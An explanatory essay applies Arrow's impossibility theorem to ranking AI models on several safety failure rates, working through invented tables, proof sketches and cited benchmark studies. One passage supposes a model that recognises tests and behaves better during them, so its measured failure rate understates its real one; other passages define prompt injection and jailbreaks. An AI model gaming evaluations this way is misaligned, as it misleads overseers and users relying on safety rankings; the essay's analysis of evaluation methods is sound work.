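# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the scoring of AI models for safety

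## What does Arrow's theorem say, and how could it apply to safety scores?

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options to rank, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking while meeting a few conditions that look mild. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the result set the agenda for today's social choice theory. Arrow received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1972.

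Arrow had citizens and public policies in mind, but his theorem covers any procedure that combines several rankings of the same things into one. Anyone who tests AI models for several kinds of unsafe behaviour and wants to publish a single list from safest to least safe faces the same kind of task.

### Failure rates

Evaluators usually test for one kind of unsafe behaviour at a time. They run a model through many trials, and the share in which it behaves unsafely is its failure rate. If a model helps with 4 out of 100 dangerous requests that it ought to refuse, its failure rate for harmful compliance is 4%. Evaluators need separate tests for other dangers, such as deception, where the model gives false or misleading information to the people it works for, and prompt injection, where the model obeys instructions that somebody has hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email.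 Each kind of failure on which evaluators compare models is a criterion.

A single criterion ranks models without any trouble. Several criteria give several rankings, and those can disagree. Take three fictional models, A, B and C, with invented failure rates:

| Criterion | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1% | 4% | 20% | A, B, C |
| Deception | 30% | 10% | 16% | B, C, A |
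| Prompt injection | 20% | 28% | 12% | C, A, B |

Each model comes first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third. If A had the lowest rate in all three rows, it would clearly be the safest. All nine numbers in the table are correct, but they don't give an overall ranking until somebody chooses how to combine the rows.

### Criteria as voters

To apply Arrow's theorem to that choice, we can treat each criterion as a voter and each model as a candidate. The ballot for harmful compliance ranks the models from the lowest failure rate to the highest, so its order is A, B, C. The full set of ballots is called the profile. The scoring rule corresponds to the election and can be any procedure that turns a profile into one overall ranking.

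A ballot of this kind holds only ordinal information, meaning which model does better on a criterion but not by how much. If A leads B by 3 percentage points on harmful compliance and B leads A by 20 on deception, each result becomes one ballot with one model above the other. The ballots also omit any view on whether a deceptive answer is worse than a harmful one. Arrow left such information out on purpose because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later traced the impossibility to this omission.

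The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kenneth May with an early use, in 1954, of criteria in place of voters. Experimenters had found that one person's preferences between pairs of options often form a cycle, and May's explanation was that people tend to favour whichever option is better on more criteria. Susan Hurley considered moral values as the criteria in 1985, and Arrow wrote a book with Hervé Raynaud in 1986 on industrial decisions with several criteria.

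The philosopher Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the idea to the choice between rival scientific theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had listed five qualities scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Okasha treated each quality as an individual with its own ranking of the theories. Boyer Kassem (2026) notes in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* that philosophers still argue over whether the comparison holds.

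AI researchers have made the same move with benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) treats each task in a benchmark as a voter and each AI system as a candidate. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies Arrow's theorem itself to benchmarks that combine one ranking per task. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats different measurements on the same questions as voters, such as accuracy, running time and length of output. This is the closest of the three to safety scoring, because harmful compliance and deception are also different kinds of quantity. All three papers study what models can do, on tests such as exam questions and language tasks, so applying their approach to safety failure rates is a further step.

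### Two ways of counting

Majority rule, the most familiar way to settle an election, can be applied to the models by comparing them two at a time and picking the one that does better on more criteria. A beats B two to one, doing better on harmful compliance (1% against 4%) and prompt injection (20% against 28%). B beats C two to one, doing better on harmful compliance and deception. Yet C also beats A two to one, doing better on deception (16% against 30%) and prompt injection (12% against 20%), even though A beats B and B beats C.

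The result is a cycle in which A is ahead of B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A. Whichever model a publisher puts at the top, two of the three criteria rank some other model above it. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called the "paradox of voting", in 1785.

The same circular outcome occurs in real measurements. Gordienko and colleagues looked at results on HELM MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The order was Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by running time, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by brevity. These three orders interlock in the same way as those in the invented table.

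A second method avoids cycles by adding up positions. Give a model 1 point for first place on a criterion, 2 for second and 3 for third, and rank the models by their totals, lowest first. This is the method of Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet. On the running example it gives:

- A: 1 + 3 + 2 = 6
- B: 2 + 1 + 3 = 6
- C: 3 + 2 + 1 = 6

A three-way tie is a coherent answer, but it doesn't help someone who has to pick a model. Averaging the percentages would break the tie, but it would also treat a percentage point of deception as equal to a percentage point of harmful compliance, which nothing in the ballots supports.

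Condorcet, Borda and others tried individual methods for more than a century. Arrow instead listed the properties a good method should have and asked which methods have them all.

### The five conditions

In terms of models and criteria, Arrow's conditions run as follows.

*Unrestricted domain.* The scoring rule must give a result for every possible profile, however the criteria order the models. Three models can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, so with three criteria the rule must handle 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.

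*Complete and transitive ranking.* The result must compare every pair of models, with ties allowed. It must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Majority counting violates transitivity in the running example. Arrow made the whole requirement part of his definition of a rule, so some writers, including Okasha, count four conditions where others count five.

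The *weak Pareto* condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires that a model rank above another overall if it has a lower failure rate on every criterion.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the overall order of two models depend only on how those two compare on each criterion, not on how either compares with a third model.

*Non-dictatorship* means that no single criterion always ranks the model with the lower failure rate on it higher overall, whatever the other criteria show. A rule that sorts models by harmful compliance, and uses deception and prompt injection only to break exact ties, violates this condition. Harmful compliance is the dictator, even though the other two criteria can affect the ranking.

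Independence is the hardest of these conditions to grasp, and Borda's method shows what it rules out. Suppose the developer of model C retrains it, and its failure rate for harmful compliance falls from 20% to 2%, while A and B stay the same. The order on that criterion is now A, C, B, so B drops from second place to third. The totals become 6 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. A and B were tied before the retraining, and now A is ahead of B because C changed. Majority counting avoids this problem because it compares A with B without considering C.

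Each method therefore breaks one condition. Majority counting can fail to produce a ranking, and adding up positions can make the order of two models depend on a third.

### The theorem

Arrow proved that no scoring rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three models and at least two, but finitely many, criteria. Equivalently, any rule that meets the first four has a dictator.

The running example shows why. A group of criteria *carries* A over B if the rule puts A above B whenever A does better on every criterion in the group and worse on all the others. Weak Pareto implies that the full set of criteria carries any model over any other. The proof shrinks that set until one criterion is left.

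Suppose that harmful compliance and prompt injection together carry A over B. In the running example A does better than B on exactly those two, so the rule has to put A above B. It also has to put C somewhere, and there are two possibilities:

1. C goes below A. Then A has come out ahead of C although it does better only on harmful compliance. By independence the same must happen in every profile where A and C compare in that way, so harmful compliance carries A over C by itself.
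2. C goes level with A or higher. Since A is above B, C must be above B as well, although C does better than B only on prompt injection. By independence again, prompt injection carries C over B by itself.

Either way, one criterion now wins a comparison against the other two. (Similar moves, with groups of criteria in place of single ones, lead from the full set down to a pair like the one assumed here.)

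The second half of the proof extends that power from one pair of models to every pair. Suppose the first possibility holds, so that harmful compliance carries A over C. Suppose also that the order on harmful compliance is A, C, B, while C comes first on the other two criteria, with A and B following in either order. The rule puts A above C because harmful compliance carries that comparison, and it puts C above B because C does better than B on all three criteria. So A must rank above B, regardless of how the two compare on deception and prompt injection. By independence, C's position can't affect how A and B are ranked, so A ranks above B in every profile where A does better than B on harmful compliance. Repeating the step with the models in different roles gives the same result for every pair, so harmful compliance is a dictator.

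Arrow's theorem is about rules that must handle every possible profile, so it does not imply that every profile causes trouble. Leaving ties aside, three criteria can order three models in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and majority counting produces a cycle in only 12 of them. The running example is one of the 12. If C's rate for harmful compliance were 2% instead of 20%, C would beat both A and B by two criteria to one, A would still beat B, and majority counting would give the order C, A, B.

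Gordienko and colleagues checked how often cycles occur in real results. Across 198,702 profiles from HELM MMLU, majority counting gave a coherent ranking in 93.65% of cases, against 66.64% for rankings generated at random. The first figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because four of the six measurements were slightly different ways of scoring the same accuracy, so they tended to agree. When the researchers combined one accuracy measure with running time and output length, the share fell to 80.84%. When they searched for cycles among accuracy and efficiency measures, they found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles are a minority of cases, but anyone who applies the method widely should expect some.

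That matters to a publisher who, to avoid suspicion, fixes the scoring rule before the results come in. The publisher cannot know whether the next batch of models will produce an easy profile or an awkward one, and Arrow's conditions apply to that situation. They do not imply that the models in a particular table have no sensible order.

The theorem also applies only when there are at least three models. With two, majority counting always gives an answer, though it may be a tie, and meets all five conditions. With three or more, the five conditions cannot all hold together, but choosing which one to give up is not a mathematical question.

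### No acceptable rule, or too many

Okasha noticed that Arrow's result and a claim of Kuhn's are close to opposites, although they sound similar. People sometimes sum up Arrow's result by saying that there is no algorithm for making collective choices, and Kuhn said that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between scientific theories.

Kuhn argued that there is no *unique* algorithm for choosing between theories, because there are many acceptable ways to combine the five criteria and no good way to choose among them. Two scientists can agree on the criteria and on how well each theory meets them, and still choose different theories because one cares more about simplicity and the other more about accuracy. Kuhn thought that both could be rational.

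Okasha separates the two claims by starting with every conceivable rule and discarding those that fall short of some minimal standard. For example, nobody could defend a rule that prefers a theory that does worse on all five criteria. On Kuhn's view, the difficulty is that many rules remain, which Okasha calls "an embarrassment of riches". If the minimal standards are Arrow's conditions, no rules remain.

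When several rules are acceptable, people can add standards to narrow the choice, or accept that careful people will sometimes reach different rankings from the same evidence. Neither response helps when no rule is acceptable, because the existing standards already exclude every rule and leave none for careful people to differ over.

Both situations are possible for safety scores. Suppose two evaluators accept every number in the running example. One puts A first because they think harmful compliance matters far more than anything else, and the other puts B first because they think the same about deception. If both of their rules are acceptable, this is Kuhn's situation, and they disagree about how much each kind of failure matters. They could narrow the disagreement by arguing about how much harm each kind does. If Arrow's conditions are all binding and a rule may use only the rankings,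 then each evaluator's rule must break at least one of the conditions, and so must any rule a mediator proposes.

Results on ordinary benchmarks give some idea of how much the choice of rule can change a ranking. Rofin and colleagues re-ranked the systems on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two public collections of language tasks, under five voting rules, and compared the results with the usual ranking by average score. On GLUE all five rules kept the same system in first place, but the human baseline moved up by as many as 13 positions out of 30. On SuperGLUE three of the five put a different system first. Each of the five rules breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions, so this is not quite a case of too many acceptable rules. To defend one of those leaderboards, a publisher would have to explain why a ranking of AI systems can do without the condition that its rule breaks.

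## Could safety criteria rank models in any order at all?

Majority counting fails on the running example because the three criteria together order the models in a cycle. If safety criteria could never produce such a cycle, majority counting would meet the rest of Arrow's conditions, at least with three criteria and no ties. But unrestricted domain requires a ranking for all 2,197 profiles, including any that nobody expects to see.

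### Why a rule should cover results that never happened

*On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha 2015) gives two reasons for making a rule cover more than the actual profile. One, from Arrow, is that people often have to choose the rule before they know the profile. The publisher in the previous section, for example, fixes the scoring rule before the results come in.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm gave a reason to consider other possible profiles even after the results are in. Suppose a publisher ranks B above A and says that the failure rates justify it. If asked what would have changed the ranking, the publisher might answer that A would have come first if its deception rate had been 5% instead of 30%, which is a claim about a profile that didn't occur. A publisher who can't make any such claim has given no reason to think that the failure rates affected the ranking.

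Both reasons support a rule that covers many profiles, but not necessarily all of them. Kolm's argument applies to the profiles that would come up in explaining the ranking, and Arrow's applies to those that nobody can exclude beforehand. Neither argument gives a reason to cover any profiles that are impossible.

### Rigid criteria

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argued that when the options are scientific theories, most profiles are impossible. Copernicus's theory of the planets is simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needs fewer circles. Morreau thinks this could not have been otherwise, because how simple a theory is depends only on the theory itself. A criterion that can order the options in only one way is *rigid*. Fit to the data isn't rigid, since the observations might have come out differently.

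Morreau shows how much this matters with a toy model of science that has seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit. There are 47,293 ways to order seven theories, counting ties, so an unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion profiles. In the toy model, simplicity allows only one order and there are 511 possible bodies of data, so at most 511 profiles can arise. In the running example, if the ranking on harmful compliance could only be A, B, C, the number of profiles would fall from 2,197 to 13 × 13 = 169.

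Okasha accepted most of this. He had some doubts about what counts as the same theory, because the philosopher David Hull had described Darwinism as a line of descent whose ideas can change a good deal. But he conceded that some criteria are probably rigid, which would make Arrow's condition too strong.

Okasha did not accept that the impossibility goes away. Arrow assumed more variety in the profiles than his result needs, and later researchers found many smaller sets of profiles on which the other conditions still conflict. Morreau would have to show that the possible profiles don't form such a set. Okasha didn't know whether they do in the simplest case, with one rigid criterion and one free one, but the economist John Weymark gave him a partial answer. If neither criterion produces ties, the other conditions are compatible, but among any three theories there is at least one pair whose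 order a single criterion always decides.

Suppose that, in the running example, harmful compliance is rigid with the order A, B, C, and the other two criteria, deception and prompt injection, are free. Consider a rule that always puts A first and ranks B against C by majority. It never produces a cycle, it respects unanimity, and it compares each pair without using information about a third model. No criterion is a dictator, because deception and prompt injection together can put C above B. The rule therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, but it is a terrible rule because A would stay at the top even if it deceived people in every trial.

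### Are any failure rates rigid?

The answer depends on what counts as the same model. "Model A" could mean one exact set of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior. Its failure rate on a fixed test with fixed settings could not have been different, apart from chance variation between runs. On this reading, none of the three criteria could have ranked the models differently, so only one profile is possible.

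That doesn't help the publisher much, because a failure rate can be fixed long before anyone knows it. Anyone can count the circles in Copernicus's theory without making observations, but the only practical way to find a model's deception rate is to run the trials. Arrow wanted a rule to cover many profiles because people don't know the profile when they choose the rule, and this is still true of safety tests even if every rate is rigid.

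"Model A" could also mean a product, whose failure rates are not fixed because developers patch and retrain their models and add filters, often in response to a bad test result. The tests change too. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested models first with direct requests and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks changed the rankings. Llama models had looked robust, but their failure rates on basic safety tests rose by amounts ranging from several times to orders of magnitude. The Claude models remained robust, and in some cases their failure rates fell.

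Some criteria can't rank their options in every possible order. Morreau pointed out that a straight line is a special case of a parabola, so the best parabola fits any data at least as well as the best line. Similarly, adding a filter that can only block answers can't make a model comply with more harmful requests, apart from chance, whichever requests the evaluators choose. But this only restricts how a criterion can order two versions of the same system. It doesn't restrict the order of models from different developers, which many safety tables compare.

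### One table can be enough

One could extend Morreau's objection and ask why a rule should handle any profile except the actual one. Economists had raised this objection against Arrow decades earlier. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, responded with *single-profile* versions of the theorem, which hold everyone's preferences fixed.

These results replace independence with a stronger condition called *neutrality*. Independence requires the rule to treat the same two models consistently from one profile to another. Neutrality also requires it to order A and C the same way as D and E whenever the two pairs compare the same way on every criterion. One table with many models can then supply the variety of comparisons that Arrow got from many profiles.

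Suppose a neutral rule puts A above C in the running example. A does better than C only on harmful compliance. Now add three more invented models to the same table:

| Criterion | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Deception | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Prompt injection | 15% | 10% | 18% |

D does better than E only on harmful compliance, just as A does against C, so the rule must rank D above E. E does better than F on every criterion, so E ranks above F by weak Pareto, and D therefore ranks above F. D does better than F on harmful compliance and prompt injection and worse on deception, just as A compares with B, so the rule must also rank A above B.

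Adding three more models, with the deception and prompt-injection rows swapped, would force B above C in the same way. The overall order would then be A, B, C, and harmful compliance would determine every comparison in the table, although no failure rate has changed.

If the rule had put C above A instead, the argument would be different, but some criterion would still be a dictator if the table were varied enough. Leaving ties aside, three criteria can order a group of three models in 36 essentially different ways (216 divided by the 6 ways of naming the models), and the table needs to contain all 36. The running example has only one group of three, so the result doesn't apply to it. A three-way tie, for instance, is neutral and has no dictator. A leaderboard of 20 models contains 1,140 groups of three, so all 36 could easily appear unless the criteria are closely related.

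Morreau proved a version of the theorem for sets of profiles that fall between a single profile and all possible profiles. A set of profiles is *rich* if every possible ordering of three options, ties included, appears somewhere in it for some three options. With a rich set and finitely many criteria, no neutral rule satisfies both weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. Morreau constructed a rich set in his toy model, with twelve theories and 52 bodies of data, even though simplicity was rigid throughout. He left open whether real science is that varied.

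So rigidity is a weaker escape than it first appears, at least for publishers who accept neutrality. Morreau doesn't think they always should, because simplicity might matter more in one science than in another. Similarly, prompt injection matters more for an agent that reads strangers' emails than for a chatbot with no access to outside content. Among models meant for the same job, though, a publisher would struggle to explain why the criteria count differently for A and C than for D and E. A leads C on harmful compliance by 19 percentage points and D leads E by only 3, which would be the obvious explanation, but a rule that uses only rankings can't consider the size of a lead.

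### Orders that can't form a cycle

Even if every profile is possible, the ones that occur might have enough structure to prevent cycles. Duncan Black described the best-known such structure in 1948. Voters often place candidates on a line from left to right, and each voter has a favourite spot and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. Rankings that fit one shared line in this way are *single-peaked*. Black proved that when rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority counting gives a complete and transitive ranking.

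With three models, the criteria are single-peaked if and only if some model never comes last, because that model can go in the middle of the line. The criteria in the running example are not single-peaked, because A comes last on deception, B on prompt injection and C on harmful compliance.

If A's and B's rates for prompt injection are swapped, so that A has 28% and B has 20%, the order on that criterion becomes C, B, A. B now never comes last, so all three criteria fit the line A, B, C, meaning that results on each criterion get worse moving away from its best model in either direction. The best model is A on harmful compliance, B on deception and C on prompt injection. B therefore beats A on deception and prompt injection, and beats C on harmful compliance and deception. C beats A on deception and prompt injection, so the majority order is B, C, A.

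A publisher doesn't need single-peaked profiles to avoid a cycle. Of the 216 profiles without ties, 168 are single-peaked, and only 12 of the other 48 produce a cycle.

Gordienko and colleagues tested two further structures. Rankings are *group-separable* if any set of models can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks one whole group above the other, though the higher group may differ between criteria. With three models, some model then never comes in the middle. Rankings are *distance-restricted* if no two criteria disagree about the order of more than one pair of models. Group-separability prevents cycles when the number of criteria is odd, and distance restriction prevents them when there are at least three criteria.

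### What the benchmark data look like

The main data came from HELM MMLU, the exam questions in 57 subjects from the previous section. The researchers chose 83 sets of models and 42 combinations of metrics, each with at least three of the six available, which gave 3,486 settings. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of these settings, group-separable on all 57 in 34.7%, and distance-restricted on all 57 in 13.2%. At least one of the three structures held on every subject in 46.5% of settings.

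The requirement that a structure hold on every subject is strict, but it is the relevant one for a publisher who wants to rely on that structure before seeing the results. Taking the subjects one at a time gives a friendlier picture. Single-peakedness then held in 69.1% of profiles, against 34.7% of random ones, which helps explain why majority counting usually gave a coherent ranking. (Adding up positions has its own trouble, since bringing in one more model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.)

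The choice of metrics made a large difference. The next table shows the share of profiles with each property when Gordienko and colleagues combined three metrics. The efficiency metrics are running time and output length.

| Metrics combined | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority gives a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
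| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

Three measures of accuracy almost always agree, so combining them leaves little disagreement to resolve. The bottom row is a better comparison for a safety table because it combines different kinds of quantity. In that row, single-peakedness fails more often than it holds.

Conflict between metrics doesn't always lead to a cycle. On the questions about human aging, GPT-4-1106 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and GPT-4-0613 gave the shortest answers. GPT-4-0613 was second on accuracy and speed, so it never came last, and majority counting put it first. This is the same structure as the running example after the swap. Among profiles where three metrics each had a different best model, about a third had at least one of the three structures.

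With three models and three metrics, majority counting gave a coherent ranking in 98.3% of profiles, but with nine models this fell to 80.0%. The 40.9% figure comes from breaking ties alphabetically, and it fell to about 30% when the researchers broke them at random. Tie-breaking matters in safety testing because several models may score exactly 0% on the same test.

The researchers also looked at two sets of results for ordinary machine-learning classifiers. On OpenML, where the metrics were accuracy, training time and running time, only 4 of 80 datasets had any of the three structures. Majority counting nevertheless ranked all the models coherently on 40 datasets, and on 21 more it found one model that beat every other. On PMLB, where the metrics were accuracy and two kinds of robustness, 17 of 63 datasets had one of the structures, and majority counting ranked all the models coherently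 on 51.

For tables that have none of the structures, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority result directly, then looking for a model that beats all the others. If there isn't one, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In the running example, the shortlist would contain all three models.

These checks are useful, but a publisher can run them only once the results exist. A publisher who promises in advance to use majority counting if the rankings pass still needs a rule for when they fail, and Arrow's theorem applies to the two rules taken together.

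### How varied are safety results?

All of this evidence concerns capability, cost and robustness. Nobody appears to have published the same tests for safety criteria, so we don't know how often harmful compliance, deception and prompt injection produce cycles on real models. There is recent evidence, though, on how closely safety scores agree with one another.

The closest thing to a direct check is *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which ran twelve models on four benchmarks covering harmful requests, prompt injection and agents that break rules to reach a goal. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank, and got 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance,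 though with four benchmarks the difference means little (p = 0.94). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) also found weak agreement, with a median correlation of 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks across 18 models.

A publisher who uses several tests of the same kind of failure often won't get the agreement seen among the accuracy metrics on HELM MMLU. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept they were supposed to measure. Rankings from benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Rankings from capability benchmarks, by contrast, often agreed as strongly between concepts as within them. So even the single "deception" row in the running example depends on the choice of test, and another test of deception might order the models differently.

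Weak correlation doesn't prove that cycles are common. Two criteria with exactly opposite rankings have the lowest possible correlation, yet both fit a single line, with their peaks at opposite ends. Some safety tests are opposed in this way. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks and found that one factor behind the scores was how readily models refuse. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, were at the opposite end from OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they also refuse harmless ones. If every safety criterion lay on a line from permissive to strict, majority counting would not produce cycles.

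The other benchmarks in that analysis do not fit this pattern. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, belonged to a second factor that had almost no correlation with strictness (0.01). A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, and the best fit needed three. A model's position between permissive and strict is therefore a poor guide to its truthfulness, and a table that includes both kinds of test is unlikely to be single-peaked.

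The risk also grows quickly with the number of models. Gordienko and colleagues calculated that, with three completely unrelated criteria, majority counting gives a coherent ranking of three models 94.4% of the time, of five models 67.6% and of nine models 14.2%. Real safety criteria are probably at least partly related, so the true figures should be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Finding out wouldn't need new experiments, because Desai and colleagues have released the scores of all 53 models on all 56 benchmarks.

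## Which of Arrow's other conditions should a safety ranking meet?

Nobody can yet rule out cycles among safety criteria, so a publisher who wants a scoring rule that works for every profile has to give up one of Arrow's other conditions. Voters in an election are owed a fair hearing, but safety criteria such as harmful compliance and deception are not. Each condition therefore has to be justified by the purpose of a safety ranking, which is usually to help somebody choose between models.

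### Lower rates on every criterion

Weak Pareto seems the easiest condition to keep. If one model has lower rates than another for harmful compliance, deception and prompt injection, a publisher who ranks it as less safe must be relying on information that isn't in the table.

A ranking that meets weak Pareto can still be wrong if the criteria leave out a kind of failure. Suppose model G has lower failure rates than model H on all three criteria, but G also occasionally deletes its users' files, which nobody tested. Ranking G first would be a mistake, caused by the incomplete list of criteria. Once the publisher adds a criterion for deleted files, G no longer has the lower rate on every criterion, so weak Pareto no longer requires G to come first.

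This reply works only for dangers that fit into a row of failure rates. A failure rate measures how often a model does something unsafe, not how much damage it does each time. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's tests, Anthropic gave a "large increase in capabilities" as its reason for not making the model generally available. More capability can make each failure worse. If G fails 1% of the time and H fails 2%, but G's failures do ten times as much damage, G is more dangerous despite its lower rate. So weak Pareto suits a ranking of how often models fail, but it suits a ranking of expected harm only if a given kind of failure does about as much damage whichever model fails.

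A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose G recognises 80% of the trials, behaves perfectly in those and fails 10% of the others. Its measured rate is 2%, but its users would see 10%. H never recognises a test and fails 5% of the time everywhere. If this happened on every criterion, weak Pareto would put G above H, and anyone who followed the ranking would pick the worse model. Giving up weak Pareto wouldn't help, though. Majority counting, adding up positions and averaging all start from the same measured rates, and they would put G first too. (If every model recognised the same share of trials, the measured rates would all be too low by the same factor, and the order on each criterion would survive.)

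The hardest case is one where the tests are accurate and complete, but people use the models differently. Suppose G and H have these failure rates:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1% | 10% |
| H | 2% | 12% |

Suppose model G fails on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and model H fails on 2% and 12%. Weak Pareto requires G to rank higher because it does better on both kinds of task. But if 90% of the tasks people give to G are hard, against 10% of those they give to H, records of real use would show G failing 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1% of the time and H failing 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.0% of the time. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

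G is still the better choice for any particular job. If a share *h* of the job's tasks are hard, G fails 1 + 9*h* percent of them and H fails 2 + 10*h* percent, so G's failure rate is one to two percentage points lower whatever the mix. The 9.1% and 3.0% reflect the mix of tasks that people gave each model. An insurer predicting next year's failures needs those figures, which a ranking of models on equal tasks doesn't provide. The ranking could even raise the number of failures, if G's first place encourages people to give it hard tasks that they would otherwise have done themselves.

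So a safety ranking should meet weak Pareto, as long as it compares models on the same basis. The condition also rules out few rankings. In the running example, no model has a lower rate than another on every criterion, so any order of A, B and C would satisfy it.

### When a third model changes the order

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is more demanding. It requires the order of models A and B to depend only on how those two compare on each criterion. Suppose a hospital has narrowed its choice to A and B. If the ranking's publisher swaps the two because another developer released a new model, the recommendation changes even though the hospital has learned nothing new about A or B.

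Zhang and Hardt, who applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks, found independence of irrelevant alternatives the most troublesome condition. In their version, the list of models can vary, and if two models compare the same way on every task in two different lists, the overall ranking must put them in the same order in both.

They looked mainly at the *mean win rate*, which is the share of a model's comparisons with other models, over all tasks, in which it does better. Stanford's HELM project, which tests language models on many tasks, used this measure for its early leaderboards. Without ties, it gives the same order as Borda's method of adding up positions, because a model in a higher position on a task beats more of its rivals there.

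Zhang and Hardt illustrate the problem with nine tasks and three models, which a fourth then joins:

| Tasks | Order before | Order after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before model 4 joins, models 1 and 2 have 10 wins each and model 3 has 7. Model 2 then beats the newcomer on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on six, so model 2 leads with 19 wins to model 1's 16. (The paper prints 17/36 as model 1's new win rate. The rankings give 16/36, but the order is the same either way.) Independence already forbids the newcomer from breaking this tie. A newcomer can also reverse an order. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 more accurate models dropped Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth.

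To see how unstable real leaderboards are, Zhang and Hardt took eleven benchmarks that use win rates. One tests code, three come from HELM, and seven come from HEIM, a similar project for image generators. For each benchmark, they kept the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for those whose addition would most disturb the order of that top fifth. They compared the size of this disturbance with the benchmark's diversity, which measures how much the rankings differ from task to task. Diversity is 0 if all the tasks give the same ranking and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

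The more diverse benchmarks were generally easier to disturb. The correlation between diversity and disturbance was 0.61 when Zhang and Hardt measured disturbance by the share of pairs that changed order, and 0.50 when they used the largest move by any one model. In more than half of the benchmarks, they could move some model by at least half the length of the list, which covers the top fifth of models. Half the list is only two places on the image benchmarks, which have 26 models, and about six on the HELM benchmarks, which have 67.

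They also tested seven benchmarks that average the scores themselves. Adding a model can't change the order of two averages, so they instead replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks every gap between models on that task without changing their order. Diversity and instability were even more strongly correlated here, at 0.96 and 0.77. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, the worst replacement changed the order of 54% of the pairs. However, the search for the worst case could randomise nearly all of a task's answers, and the figure fell to 13% when at least half had to stay correct. Shrinking a task's gaps has the same effect as giving the task less weight in the average, so this experiment tests the effect of weights and provides little evidence about the effect of third models.

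The result for win rates should concern publishers of safety rankings, because they want diverse criteria, each meant to catch a danger that the others miss. A publisher could make the ranking more stable by choosing tests that agree, but then most of the tests would be redundant.

HELM has since replaced its mean win rate with a mean score. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) made the change in *HELM Capabilities* because the win rate depends on which models are compared and because small changes in scores can swap models' positions.

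### Model X

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose a fourth developer releases model X, with failure rates of 39% for harmful compliance, 20% for deception and 24% for prompt injection. C does better than X on all three criteria, so nobody who can choose C should choose X.

With X on the list, the order is A, B, C, X on harmful compliance, B, C, X, A on deception and C, A, X, B on prompt injection. X pushes A down one place on deception and B down one place on prompt injection, but it never finishes ahead of C. The three-way tie at 6 becomes 6 for C, 7 for A and B, and 10 for X, so C is now in first place.

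Some publishers keep the sizes of the differences and rescale the scores to the observed range. On each criterion they subtract the lowest rate on the list and divide by the gap between the lowest and the highest, so that the best model gets 0 and the worst gets 1. Then they add up the results. This method is also sensitive to X:

| Total of rescaled scores | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
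| Without X | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.30 | |
| With X | 1.50 | 1.08 | 0.80 | 2.25 |

Adding X changes the order from B, C, A to C, B, A because of the row for harmful compliance. Without X, the rates in that row run from 1% to 20%, so C, at 20%, scores 1. X extends the range to 39%, which lowers C's score to 0.5. X's other two rates fall inside the existing ranges, so the scores in those rows stay the same.

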